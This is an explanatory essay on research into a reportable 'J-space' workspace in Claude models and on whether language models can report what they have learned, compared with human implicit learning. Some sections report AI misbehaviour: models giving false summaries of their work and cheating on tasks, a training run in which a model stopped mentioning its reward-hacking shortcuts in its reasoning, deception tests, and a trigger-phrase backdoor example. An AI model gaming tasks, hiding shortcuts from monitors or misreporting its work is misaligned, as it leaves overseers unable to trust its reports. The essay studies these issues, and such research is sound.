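Some language models seem to have a small part of their activity that they can both report and reason with, while most of their processing happens outside it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found such a part in several of Anthropic's Claude models and called it the J-space. It does much of what a workspace does in global workspace theory, although a transformer has no loops through which activity could sustain itself. In two of the experiments, the models performed a task well without using the J-space, which resembles what research on implicit skill has found in humans.

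### Finding the words a model is ready to say

Workspace theorists treat report as the main sign that information has entered the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues began from the same idea and looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and a position in a text. Calculate how a very small change to the residual stream there would change the residual stream at the last layer, at that position and at later ones. The table of these effects is a Jacobian.
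2. Average the Jacobians over many positions in 1,000 texts.
3. Take the model's activity at the same layer in a new text, multiply it by the average table, and convert the result into a score for every word.

In symbols,

*J* = average of ∂**z**/∂**h**

lens(**h**) = softmax(*U* · norm(*J* · **h**))

Here **h** is the residual stream at the chosen layer, **z** is the residual stream at the last layer, and *U* is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its last layer into token scores. The norm step rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

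Suppose that **h** had only two numbers and the vocabulary only two words. On average, raising the first number by 1 adds 3 to the score for "spider" and 1 to the score for "ant". Raising the second number by 1 adds nothing to "spider" and 2 to "ant". If **h** is (2, 1), "spider" scores 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6 and "ant" scores 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, so the lens ranks "spider" first (ignoring the rescaling).

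The averaging is essential because, in any one text, a pattern of activity may lead to a word for reasons specific to that text. Averaging keeps only the effects that hold across many texts, so the lens lists words that the activity generally makes the model more likely to say, even if the model is not about to say them.

Each token has its own J-lens vector, such as (3, 0) for "spider" in the example. A model has more tokens than its residual stream has numbers, so adding enough of these vectors together could produce almost any pattern of activity. The J-space therefore includes only patterns made by adding positive amounts of a few vectors, usually no more than 25. About 25 are typically active at once. Together, the active vectors never account for more than 10 percent of the variance in the model's activity.

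The J-space resembles a workspace only in the middle of the model. In about the first 38% of layers, the lens gives mostly noise. From there until about 92% of the way through the model, it lists concepts relevant to the task, which often persist over many words. After that, it lists the word the model is about to write.

### Swapping soccer for rugby and spiders for ants

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Gurnee and colleagues told it to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". They then replaced the "Soccer" vector with an equal amount of the "Rugby" vector, and the model answered "Rugby".

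The rest of the model's activity might also represent soccer and influence the answer just as much. To test this, the researchers recorded the model's full activity for each concept and split it into a J-space part, which 16 J-lens vectors could reproduce, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. They adjusted both parts to the same strength and repeated the swaps.

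Such swaps will affect a model's output, because the researchers chose the J-lens vectors for their effect on words. Questions that take two steps are a better test. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires working out that the animal is a spider, but the answer doesn't have to include the word "spider". When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

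The table shows the percentage of trials in which each kind of swap worked. A naming swap worked if the new item reached the model's top five answers. In the separate set of 90 two-step questions, a swap worked if the new answer came first.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors alone | 88 | 60 |
| J-space part of the concept | 59 | 61 |
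| Remainder | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space activity held fixed | 0 | 6 |

The last row suggests that the remainder influences answers mainly by putting the concept back into the J-space at a later layer. Swapping "spider" took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping the answer, so the model apparently uses the concept of a spider before it has worked out the number. This makes it less likely that the "spider" vector works only because it contains a little of "8", in which case the model would not be reasoning from spiders.

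A workspace should also make the same content available for many purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question, however, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a form that the vectors for number words do not match.

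The researchers also found part of the route from the J-space to the model's reports. About 1 percent of the attention heads in the middle layers copy J-space content from one position to another especially strongly and accurately. In a version of Lindsey's test, switching off these heads reduced the model's rate of reporting an injected concept from 54 to 9 percent. Switching them off changed the model's most likely next word at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for random heads.

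### Calling a passage French and continuing it in Spanish

In the first of the two experiments closest to implicit skill, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages whose language was obvious but never stated, then gave it tasks that all depended on the language. The table shows the results for a Spanish passage, before and after they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read the question.

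| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |

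For the last task, the researchers had put a French sentence into the Spanish passage. A model that compared this sentence with the swapped label, "French", should have detected no mismatch. Results were similar across eight passages.

"Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all the tasks, including those that did not depend on it, so finding a concept there does not show that the model is using it for the task at hand. The model's statement about the language comes from the label in the J-space, while its writing relies on something else. The two normally agree, but after the swap the model states the wrong language while still writing in the correct one.

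### Counting characters without a count

The second experiment used text with line breaks at a regular width. To continue such text properly, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains, and earlier research had found that models do this. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven such passages and set three tasks for each.

When the model only had to continue the passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, and no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 positions in the prompt. When they asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at more positions, although the model never wrote a number.

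The researchers then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. The model's answer changed from 46 to 65, and from "F" to "S", but it kept breaking lines in the same place. The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than they seem, because a swap can do little when there are no numbers in the J-space to swap. The language experiment is better evidence that a skill can be unaffected by what is in the J-space, while the line-length experiment is better evidence that a skill can run with nothing relevant there.

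A test of grammar gave a similar result. When a passage called for an adjective next, the model supplied "unacceptable", but no word for "adjective" appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked beforehand which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage, and the model answered correctly.

Putting a label into the J-space also seems not to change the underlying knowledge. When researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, the word "python" rose sharply in the lens, but a measure of how the rest of the model's activity represented the code hardly changed. By contrast, a real past-tense sentence raised a similar measure of tense by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

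### Naming France and avoiding it

Dehaene and Naccache suggested giving Claude a test like Jacoby's process dissociation procedure, in which people first try to produce what they have learned and then try to avoid it. Gurnee and colleagues wrote descriptions that implied a concept, such as one of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a different one, then removed the "France" vector from different layers.

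Removing the vector for France from layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction, as expected if those layers prepare the next word. Removing it from layers 38 to 54 had almost no effect when the model was told to name the country, but made it say "France" about five times as often when told to avoid it. Removing the vector for a different country had a much smaller effect.

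The model could still produce the answer but was worse at withholding it. By Jacoby's reasoning, it had lost conscious knowledge and kept an unconscious influence. The fivefold rise started from a low level, though, because the researchers used only the 63 descriptions for which the model initially had at most a 15 percent chance of failing to avoid the concept.

### What a model can do without its J-space

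Gurnee and colleagues also tried suppressing the J-space in general. At each position in a text, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was likely to output next. Most of the model's predictions of ordinary text changed little, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero when they removed the vectors across the widest range of layers.

The researchers then tested 14 kinds of task. Sonnet 4.5 remained about as good as before at judging whether sentences were grammatical, recognizing positive and negative reviews, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. It became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarizing, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer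 had to hold the intermediate results internally.

The grammar result fits the human case well, since native speakers also spot errors without bringing any rule to mind. Other results are harder to predict. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not need the J-space, but the model also became worse than Haiku at answering trivia questions. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot tell in advance which tasks will need it. They suggest that one could define a task as automatic for a model if it does not need the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition and could not count as evidence.

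Suppressing the J-space also made models' accounts of their stream of consciousness flatter and more mechanical, though still fluent. It had the same effect on their descriptions of how another person would feel while opening a letter, so the J-space seems to support vivid writing about experience in general. These results are not evidence that the models were reporting experiences of their own.

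### Training a model on what it would say if asked

If a model reasons with things it could say, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They took 10,000 tasks, stopped the model partway through each, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" A copy of Haiku that received no further training wrote the answers with the help of ethical principles from Anthropic. The researchers then trained Haiku on these answers, without showing it the principles or training it on the tasks.

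In the tests that followed, nobody asked the model to reflect. In one set, the model played an agent that had planted a software bug and had to report on its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In another set, its instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

Words such as "ethical" and "truth" also became more common in the J-space during these tests. When the researchers removed the vectors for 176 such words, the trained model's dishonesty score rose back to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. On the deception test, removing 63 vectors raised the trained model's score only to 0.23 but raised the untrained model's to 0.48, so part of the effect on that test did not come from the training.

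In Berry and Broadbent's sugar factory task, a verbal explanation improved what people said about the task but not how well they did it. In this experiment, training on words alone changed the model's behavior. This may be because controlling the factory is a practiced skill, whereas admitting to a planted bug is a decision a model can reason about. The experiment does not show that training on descriptions would change a skill that bypasses the J-space, such as breaking lines.

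### What the lens misses

The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. On a question that required thinking of photosynthesis, it showed only the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues developed a version for longer words that found "photosynthesis", but it sometimes showed the answer without the intermediate steps.

The lens also lists words without showing how they are related. If it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader cannot tell whether the model has connected them. Some lists make no sense to a human reader. The researchers regard the J-space as an approximation of whatever workspace the model has, and they do not know how information enters it. They also cannot say whether the first third of the model lacks workspace content or the lens fails to read it there.

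### Dehaene and Naccache's response

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They think the J-space closely parallels their own theory in its small size, its wide influence on the rest of the model and its role in deliberate reasoning. They are also struck that a workspace emerged from training without anyone designing it. They are not neutral, since the result supports their theory and they discussed drafts of the paper with Anthropic. However, their questions led to several of its experiments.

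Gurnee and colleagues tested for something like ignition by giving the model blends of two country names. In the early layers, activity in the J-space changed gradually with the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Activity outside the J-space also began to switch, but somewhat later and less sharply.

Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active concepts was too many, since most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. In further tests, when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at a time, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, the J-space soon contained nearly all 80 animals on the list, including those the model had not yet read. This looks more like one idea, "animals", than 80 separate ones.

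Dehaene and Naccache remain more doubtful about self-monitoring, the second component of consciousness in their account. One result hints at it. When the researchers told the model not to think about something while it copied a sentence, the forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the J-space. So did the word "damn," in 82 percent of trials, compared with 30 percent in a version of the model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. But the model may have been responding to the instruction rather than to its own failure. Dehaene and Naccache want further tests of whether the J-space contains the model's confidence in its answers and its awareness of errors.

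### A set, a stream or a workspace

Anthropic published two other invited responses with theirs in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one of them, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long separate three claims that are easy to run together:

- **A privileged set.** Some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
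- **A privileged stream.** These representations also form a unified system, in which they compete for entry, influence one another and act through shared mechanisms.
- **A workspace in the full sense.** The stream also connects specialized modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them.

They find the evidence for a privileged set strong, but the signs of a stream, such as the attention heads that copy J-space content, inconclusive. Perhaps some representations are accessible because they are useful in arithmetic and others because they are useful in fiction, with little connection between them. The lens would pick out both kinds, because both affect later words. The third claim, about separate modules, is less established still, since Gurnee and colleagues did not look for such modules and do not claim to have found any.

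For self-report, the privileged set of reportable representations matters most. A model could report what it is thinking about even if those representations did not form a single system. A stream would matter for asking whether one reportable thought can block another.

Neel Nanda, who leads research on the workings of language models at Google DeepMind, wrote the other response. He accepts that models have a kind of working memory and takes no firm view on whether it resembles a global workspace. He suggests why it would be tied to words. A model that reads "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" before it is clear whether the fact will be needed. Many later processes might use that fact, so it is efficient for all of them to read it in the same form. Some of those processes lead the model to output "basketball", which would tend to align the shared form with the word.

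Nanda and two students tried to repeat some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model. He describes the core claims as replicated, but the detailed results were mixed:

- Swapping items in the naming task had a weak effect in the expected direction.
- The model could hold a concept in mind on request with moderate success.
- The bands of layers were less distinct than in Claude.
- Experiments with translation and misspelled words worked.
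- Experiments with poetry and arithmetic did not.
- In two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.

The last result means the Qwen experiment does not support the claim about two-step reasoning. The model's representations of "France" and "Paris" may be similar enough that swapping one partly swaps the other. Nanda thinks the questions may have been too easy, and that the failures may be due to a weaker model or mistakes in the replication. The evidence for reasoning through the J-space therefore comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

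### Can a model summon what it does automatically?

The J-space contains no count of the line's length while the model is breaking lines, but the count appears when someone asks for it. In workspace theory's terms, the line length is more like preconscious information, which needs only attention to enter the workspace, than like information with no route there. So a habit's absence from the J-space while a model is acting on it does not show that the model cannot describe the habit.

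It is less certain that a model reports the same count it uses to break lines. Being asked for the length might make it count again, much as people in the repeating-sequence experiments may rediscover the sequence by searching for it. The report would then be accurate but would not draw on the skill. An experimenter could test this by altering the activity that controls the line breaks and checking whether the reported length changes too.

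The successful cases are also easy because "Spanish", "adjective" and "46" are familiar answers to familiar questions. A rule such as "size comes before color" can't be expressed in a single word, so the lens could miss it even if it were in the model's workspace. A word in the J-space also falls short of a self-report because it doesn't show what the word refers to. If "risk" appears there while a model chooses between lotteries, it may refer to the lotteries, the user or the model's own willingness to gamble.

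Models learn to break lines and write Spanish from an enormous amount of text, much of which also discusses line lengths and languages. A habit from fine-tuning comes from far less training and may have no such connection with words. Gurnee and colleagues found traces of fine-tuned dispositions in the J-space of two models, but they did not test whether the models could report them. Storing a disposition in the right range of layers may not be enough to make it reportable. In Atkinson and colleagues' Qwen model, the layers that mattered most for choices before the reports became faithful, and those that mattered most afterwards, would all fall within the J-space's range if Qwen's layers were arranged like Claude's. In Claude, the components that read from the J-space are most common early in that range, so a preference that appears late in the range would have fewer processes left to put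 it into words.

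## Where does the analogy between people and models break down?

The argument from people to models works only if models share whatever keeps people from stating what they have learned. A structural difference can remove that obstacle or add one that people don't have. For example, a transformer lacks the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain. But Claude seems able to keep information available to report without them, so other differences may matter more.

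| Difference | People | Language models | Likely effect on habits that models cannot report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Partly separate systems for skills and facts | One set of weights with a loose division of labor | Fewer |
| Learning | Practice and single events both leave lasting traces | Training changes the weights, a prompt affects only one conversation | More after training, fewer within a prompt |
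| Medium | Many skills end in movement | Behavior and report both end in words | Slightly fewer, but wrong reports sound better |
| Source | People learn self-description from others, alongside their own experience | Human text, plus training on how to answer | More missing or borrowed reports |
| Continuity | One life, partly remembered | No memory of training, many possible characters | More |
| Measurement | Few questions, which may change the person | Unlimited questions to identical copies | None, but researchers can find them more easily |

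### One set of weights for skills and facts

Amnesic patients can learn skills without remembering the lessons. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also cites the reverse case, from a 1996 study by Barbara Knowlton and colleagues. Patients with a poorly functioning neostriatum, a region deep in the brain involved in habits, failed to learn a habit-like classification task but remembered the training sessions. Together, these findings are good evidence that people have partly separate systems for learning skills and habits and for remembering events.

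If people struggle to describe their skills because the brain stores skills and facts separately, models should struggle less, because a transformer stores both in the same weights. But different parts of the network may still handle each. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the MLPs as the main components for factual recall, while some attention heads copy patterns from earlier in the prompt.

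Peng and colleagues tested this division in a small transformer with 25 million parameters. They first taught it sequences of random tokens, which it could only memorize, and a procedure for exploring a network of connected points. Then they froze everything except one kind of component and taught the model either a second procedure or new random sequences. They treated attention as two components, one that determines which positions to read from and one that determines what information to retrieve from them.

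| Component that could change | New procedure, percent correct | New sequences, bits stored per parameter | Old sequences kept after learning the procedure, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: where to read | about 91 | 1.54 | 54 |
| Attention: what to bring back | about 91 | 2.30 | 19 |
| MLPs | 90.5 | 2.80 | 28 |

The MLPs nearly matched attention on the procedure, but they had almost four times as many parameters as either attention component. When the researchers trained only an equal number of MLP parameters, accuracy fell to about 86 percent. The division was sharper in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training only its MLPs let it memorize 92.2 percent of a set of facts, compared with 1.0 percent from training only the weights that determine where attention reads.

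What Peng and colleagues call a double dissociation concerns which component learns a task best. Removing any one component from the small model destroyed both abilities, whereas brain damage can destroy one and leave the other working.

The components also depend on one another. In another experiment, the researchers erased one component of a model that had memorized random sequences, then retrained the whole model on a tenth of them. Up to 42 percent of the information about the other sequences came back when they had erased the weights that determine where to read, but almost none came back when they had erased the MLPs. So the MLPs had held the information, and erasing the other weights had only removed the model's access to it. This is a mechanical example of knowledge that is present but out of reach, although the experiment tested whether the model could recite the sequences, not whether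 it could describe itself.

Other research divides the weights differently. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of the weights that matter to few texts and removed them from three layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. The model could then recite only 3 to 16 percent of the passages it had memorized, but it kept 74 to 86 percent of its accuracy on factual questions and 95 to 106 percent on logical reasoning. These results resemble the human division, but the model kept only 66 to 74 percent of its accuracy on arithmetic. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

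Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model had either memorized arithmetic problems or relied on narrowly used parts of the weights for exact calculation. Both fit what Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which added two numbers partly by using something like a memorized fact about their last digits. Common facts, such as a country's largest city, also survived the edit much better than rare ones, such as the head of a company. The more important division in a transformer may therefore be between widely shared and narrowly used parts. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) cites work in which a single direction in a model's activity separates reasoning from factual recall, but a model could have such a direction without having separate stores for the two.

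Although none of these experiments asked a model to report anything, they make it unlikely that models keep skills in a separate store that their verbal reports can't draw on. A model's habits can still be hard to report for other reasons, such as the layer they are stored in, as in Atkinson and colleagues' experiments.

### Learning from practice and learning from a prompt

A person can learn from one event or from years of practice, and both change the brain. A language model's two ways of learning are more distinct. Training changes its weights gradually and permanently, while a prompt doesn't change them, and whatever the model learns from the prompt is lost when the conversation ends. A person can also practice a rule they were told until they have a skill that no longer depends on the rule, but practice within a conversation can't build such a skill into a model's weights.

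Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitMemBench*, set out to test implicit memory in 17 models, mostly from 2025. They wrote 300 items of three kinds, each with a learning phase, a distraction and a test in which only the first response counts:

- **Procedural learning.** The model learns an unfamiliar rule, such as *a* Ω *b* = 2*a* + *b*², from a statement and a few examples. After up to 15 exchanges about similar but different rules, it has to apply the original one. For instance, 3 Ω 2 is 6 + 4 = 10.
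- **Conditioning.** A software tool fails every time the user asks to "run diagnostics". After some unrelated conversation, the user asks again, and the model should choose another tool or give a warning.
- **Priming.** The conversation contains a vivid passage on a theme such as the deep sea, then something technical. The model then invents names for a new product, and another model judges how far they echo the theme, compared with names written after a neutral passage.

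The table gives the scores in percent.

| | Procedural learning | Conditioning | Priming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the best model) | 76.3 | 69.7 | 49.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | 75.3 | 64.0 | 49.7 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.7 | 41.7 | 48.6 | 55.7 |
| Five doctoral students | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The perfect human scores are a reason to doubt that the benchmark measures implicit memory. People make many mistakes when they judge letter strings in implicit learning experiments, so the five people who made none on the benchmark had probably just remembered what they were told. The perfect priming score is especially puzzling because the highest band in the judge's instructions ends at 95.

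For models, too, the benchmark mostly tests the use of information in the prompt. The procedural items include explicit rules, and the model can still access the whole conversation during the test. Qin and colleagues also did not ask the models what they had learned, so the scores don't measure whether a model can state it.

Models succeeded on 75.0 percent of tasks that required them to adopt a preference, but only 17.6 percent of those that required them to stop doing something. They almost never stopped using jargon after a user seemed confused by it. Attention heads that copy earlier patterns may contribute to these failures. In Qin and colleagues' sample conditioning item, the assistant repeatedly uses a failing tool, so a model that continues the pattern will use it again.

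When researchers gave a small Qwen model the essential lesson directly, its conditioning score rose from 35.7 to 76.0 percent, so it could follow the lesson but often failed to learn it from experience. By contrast, people running the sugar factory controlled it no better after an explanation.

A model can reread the examples in its prompt, but this helps it report what it has learned from them only if it can also work out what they have in common. GPT-3 could not state the rule behind the strings in its prompt, and GPT-3.5 identified hidden cities better from its training than from its prompt.

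Some agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) turn past successes and failures into written workflows or instructions, which they load when needed. *Learning to Remember* (2026) calls this procedural memory and points out that people can inspect it. Unlike human procedural memory, an agent's written skill is explicit from the start, although the written version can leave out why it worked. An agent that succeeded through a shortcut specific to one test may save the shortcut as a general method. It would then describe the method accurately but give the wrong reason for why it works.

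### When the skill and the report both end in words

A golfer has to translate a swing into words to describe it, but a model produces text both when it gives bad advice and when it reports doing so. Models may therefore avoid the difficulty that people have in describing motor skills.

Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, argue that language does more than express finished thoughts. People learn a category more easily when it has a name or when its parts are easy to name. Interfering with language makes it harder for them to learn rules or attend to one feature of an object. After a stroke that damages language, some people struggle to see that cherries and bricks are alike in color. A vocabulary contains distinctions that earlier speakers found useful, and Lupyan et al. think models acquire many of these from text. If so, a habit a model learns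 in training is more likely to match a named concept.

Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues dispute the role of language in human thought. The brain areas that respond to sentences show little activity when people do arithmetic or think about what someone else believes, which suggests that people can think without language. Lupyan et al. reply that a process can become separate from language with expertise even if language helped to form it. For self-report, the separation may matter more than how the process formed, because a skill that once relied on words might no longer be connected to them.

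English speakers cannot state the rule for adjective order, even though both following the rule and stating it involve language. This shared medium isn't enough to let people report the rule, and Song and colleagues' results on grammar judgments suggest that it isn't enough for models either.

A model's learned behavior and its reports about that behavior are both text, so training the behavior can interfere with the reports. For example, training Agarwal's recipe models suppressed the words they needed to report accurately. A golfer who learns not to lift their head can still say the word "head" when describing what they learned.

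A person who has no idea how they balance on a bicycle will often hesitate when asked to explain it, but a model's fluency can hide its errors. According to *why do models task game*, which is mainly about DeepSeek v4 Pro, models sometimes misrepresent the work they have done even though their reasoning contains no plan to deceive. Typically they write something like "Let me summarize what I've done" and then give a false summary. Models that cheated more on tasks also tended to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that doesn't exist. It is unclear whether the false summaries come from an intention to deceive or from a habit of writing whatever sounds plausible. The second would be confabulation, which a reader could not detect from the wording alone.

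The shared medium probably allows some reports that would otherwise be missing, but it does more to make reports sound good than to make them accurate.

### Learning how to talk about oneself

People also learn from others how to describe themselves. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained their choice of stockings with a theory that anyone could have supplied. But people learn these descriptions while engaging in the behavior they describe, and can sometimes notice that one doesn't fit. A model is trained on many descriptions that people wrote of themselves. Its developers then train it to answer questions about itself, and may reward or penalize those answers directly. This training can change the model's reports without changing the behavior they describe.

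Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example from October 2026, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. In a small training run that did not contribute to any released model, a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly) also reached the model's written reasoning.

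During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because the two measurements may not cover the same solutions. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the omissions.

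The incident shows how easily training can make what a model writes about its work differ from what it does. It is weaker evidence about implicit knowledge, because the model may represent a shortcut and be able to describe it even when it doesn't mention it. In that case, the model is leaving out information that it can access. Google's figures also concern reasoning that the model wrote while working, and we can't tell from the quoted passage whether it would have reported the shortcuts if asked afterwards.

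A model may fail to report something it has learned because training rewarded it for answering differently, and someone who saw only the finished model might mistake this for implicit knowledge. Human experiments have a milder version of this problem. People can be reluctant to admit to an attitude, but nobody has spent months rewarding them for certain kinds of answers. Models will therefore probably fail to report what they have learned more often than people do, and a smaller share of those failures will involve implicit learning.

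### Whose disposition is it?

People can often work out their habits from memory. Someone who recalls turning down three risky jobs can conclude that they are cautious, even if they have never felt any aversion to risk. A model that learned to gamble from thousands of examples cannot recall any of them. It has to answer from what training left in its weights, so it will be unable to report some habits that a person could infer. An agent that keeps records of its past conversations can infer some of its habits from them, but those records don't cover its training.

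The same gap makes an accurate report more impressive, because the model cannot have inferred it from choices it remembers making.

It is harder to tell whose habit a model is describing than whose habit a person is describing. Plunkett and colleagues trained one model on the preferences of 100 characters, including Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings. That preference is in the model's weights, but the model may still be right when it answers as a chatbot and says it has no views on ceilings. Similarly, a model trained to gamble only after a certain phrase could truthfully say that it is cautious if nobody has used the phrase. A researcher who asked about these habits without invoking the character or using the phrase would wrongly record a failed self-report.

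People's behavior also changes with their surroundings. Someone may be bold at work and timid at home, but they remember both, so at home they can usually describe how they act at work. Nothing carries over between a model's conversations except its weights and whatever text someone supplies.

It is safest to treat a disposition as belonging to a model under a particular kind of prompt. A fair test should either observe the behavior and ask about it under the same kind of prompt, or name the character in the question. The 100-character experiments named the character, and the models could often keep the characters apart. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that when a question asks only about "you", as is more usual, the answer may describe a familiar type of AI assistant rather than the particular model.

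### Copies, resets and repeated questions

Because models are easy to study, tests on them avoid several weaknesses of the tests used on people, as well as the unreliable scores that come from asking too few questions. But being easy to study does not make it easier for a model to report its own habits.

Questioning people while they learn can make them more aware of what they are learning, as in Baeyens and colleagues' experiment. A researcher can save a copy of a model at any point in training, question the copy as much as they like, and continue training the original. Atkinson and colleagues could follow reports through training only because their questions did not affect the training.

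Researchers can also use copies of a model to address Smith and Miller's objection to Nisbett and Wilson, that no individual can know what they would have done in the other condition. They can give the same model the same prompt with and without the suspected cause. Experiments like Peng and colleagues' go further by erasing a component and observing what comes back. Psychologists can do something similar only after a stroke or an operation, and the damage is never as precise.

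Some problems are specific to studying models. Thousands of answers from one model measure that model precisely, but they are evidence about only that model. The delay between skill and report in Qwen, for instance, did not appear in Gemma. Researchers also often use other models to grade answers. In ImplicitMemBench, models graded 94 percent of the items, though the ranking hardly changed when Qin and colleagues used a second judge.

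Altering a model's internals can put it into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, so its response may reveal little about what it normally does. Psychologists can also usually find participants who have never heard of the experiment, whereas a model's training data probably contains descriptions of Reber's artificial grammar experiments and Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, along with what people typically say when asked to explain themselves. A model that gives the typical human answer may be confabulating as people do or repeating those descriptions.
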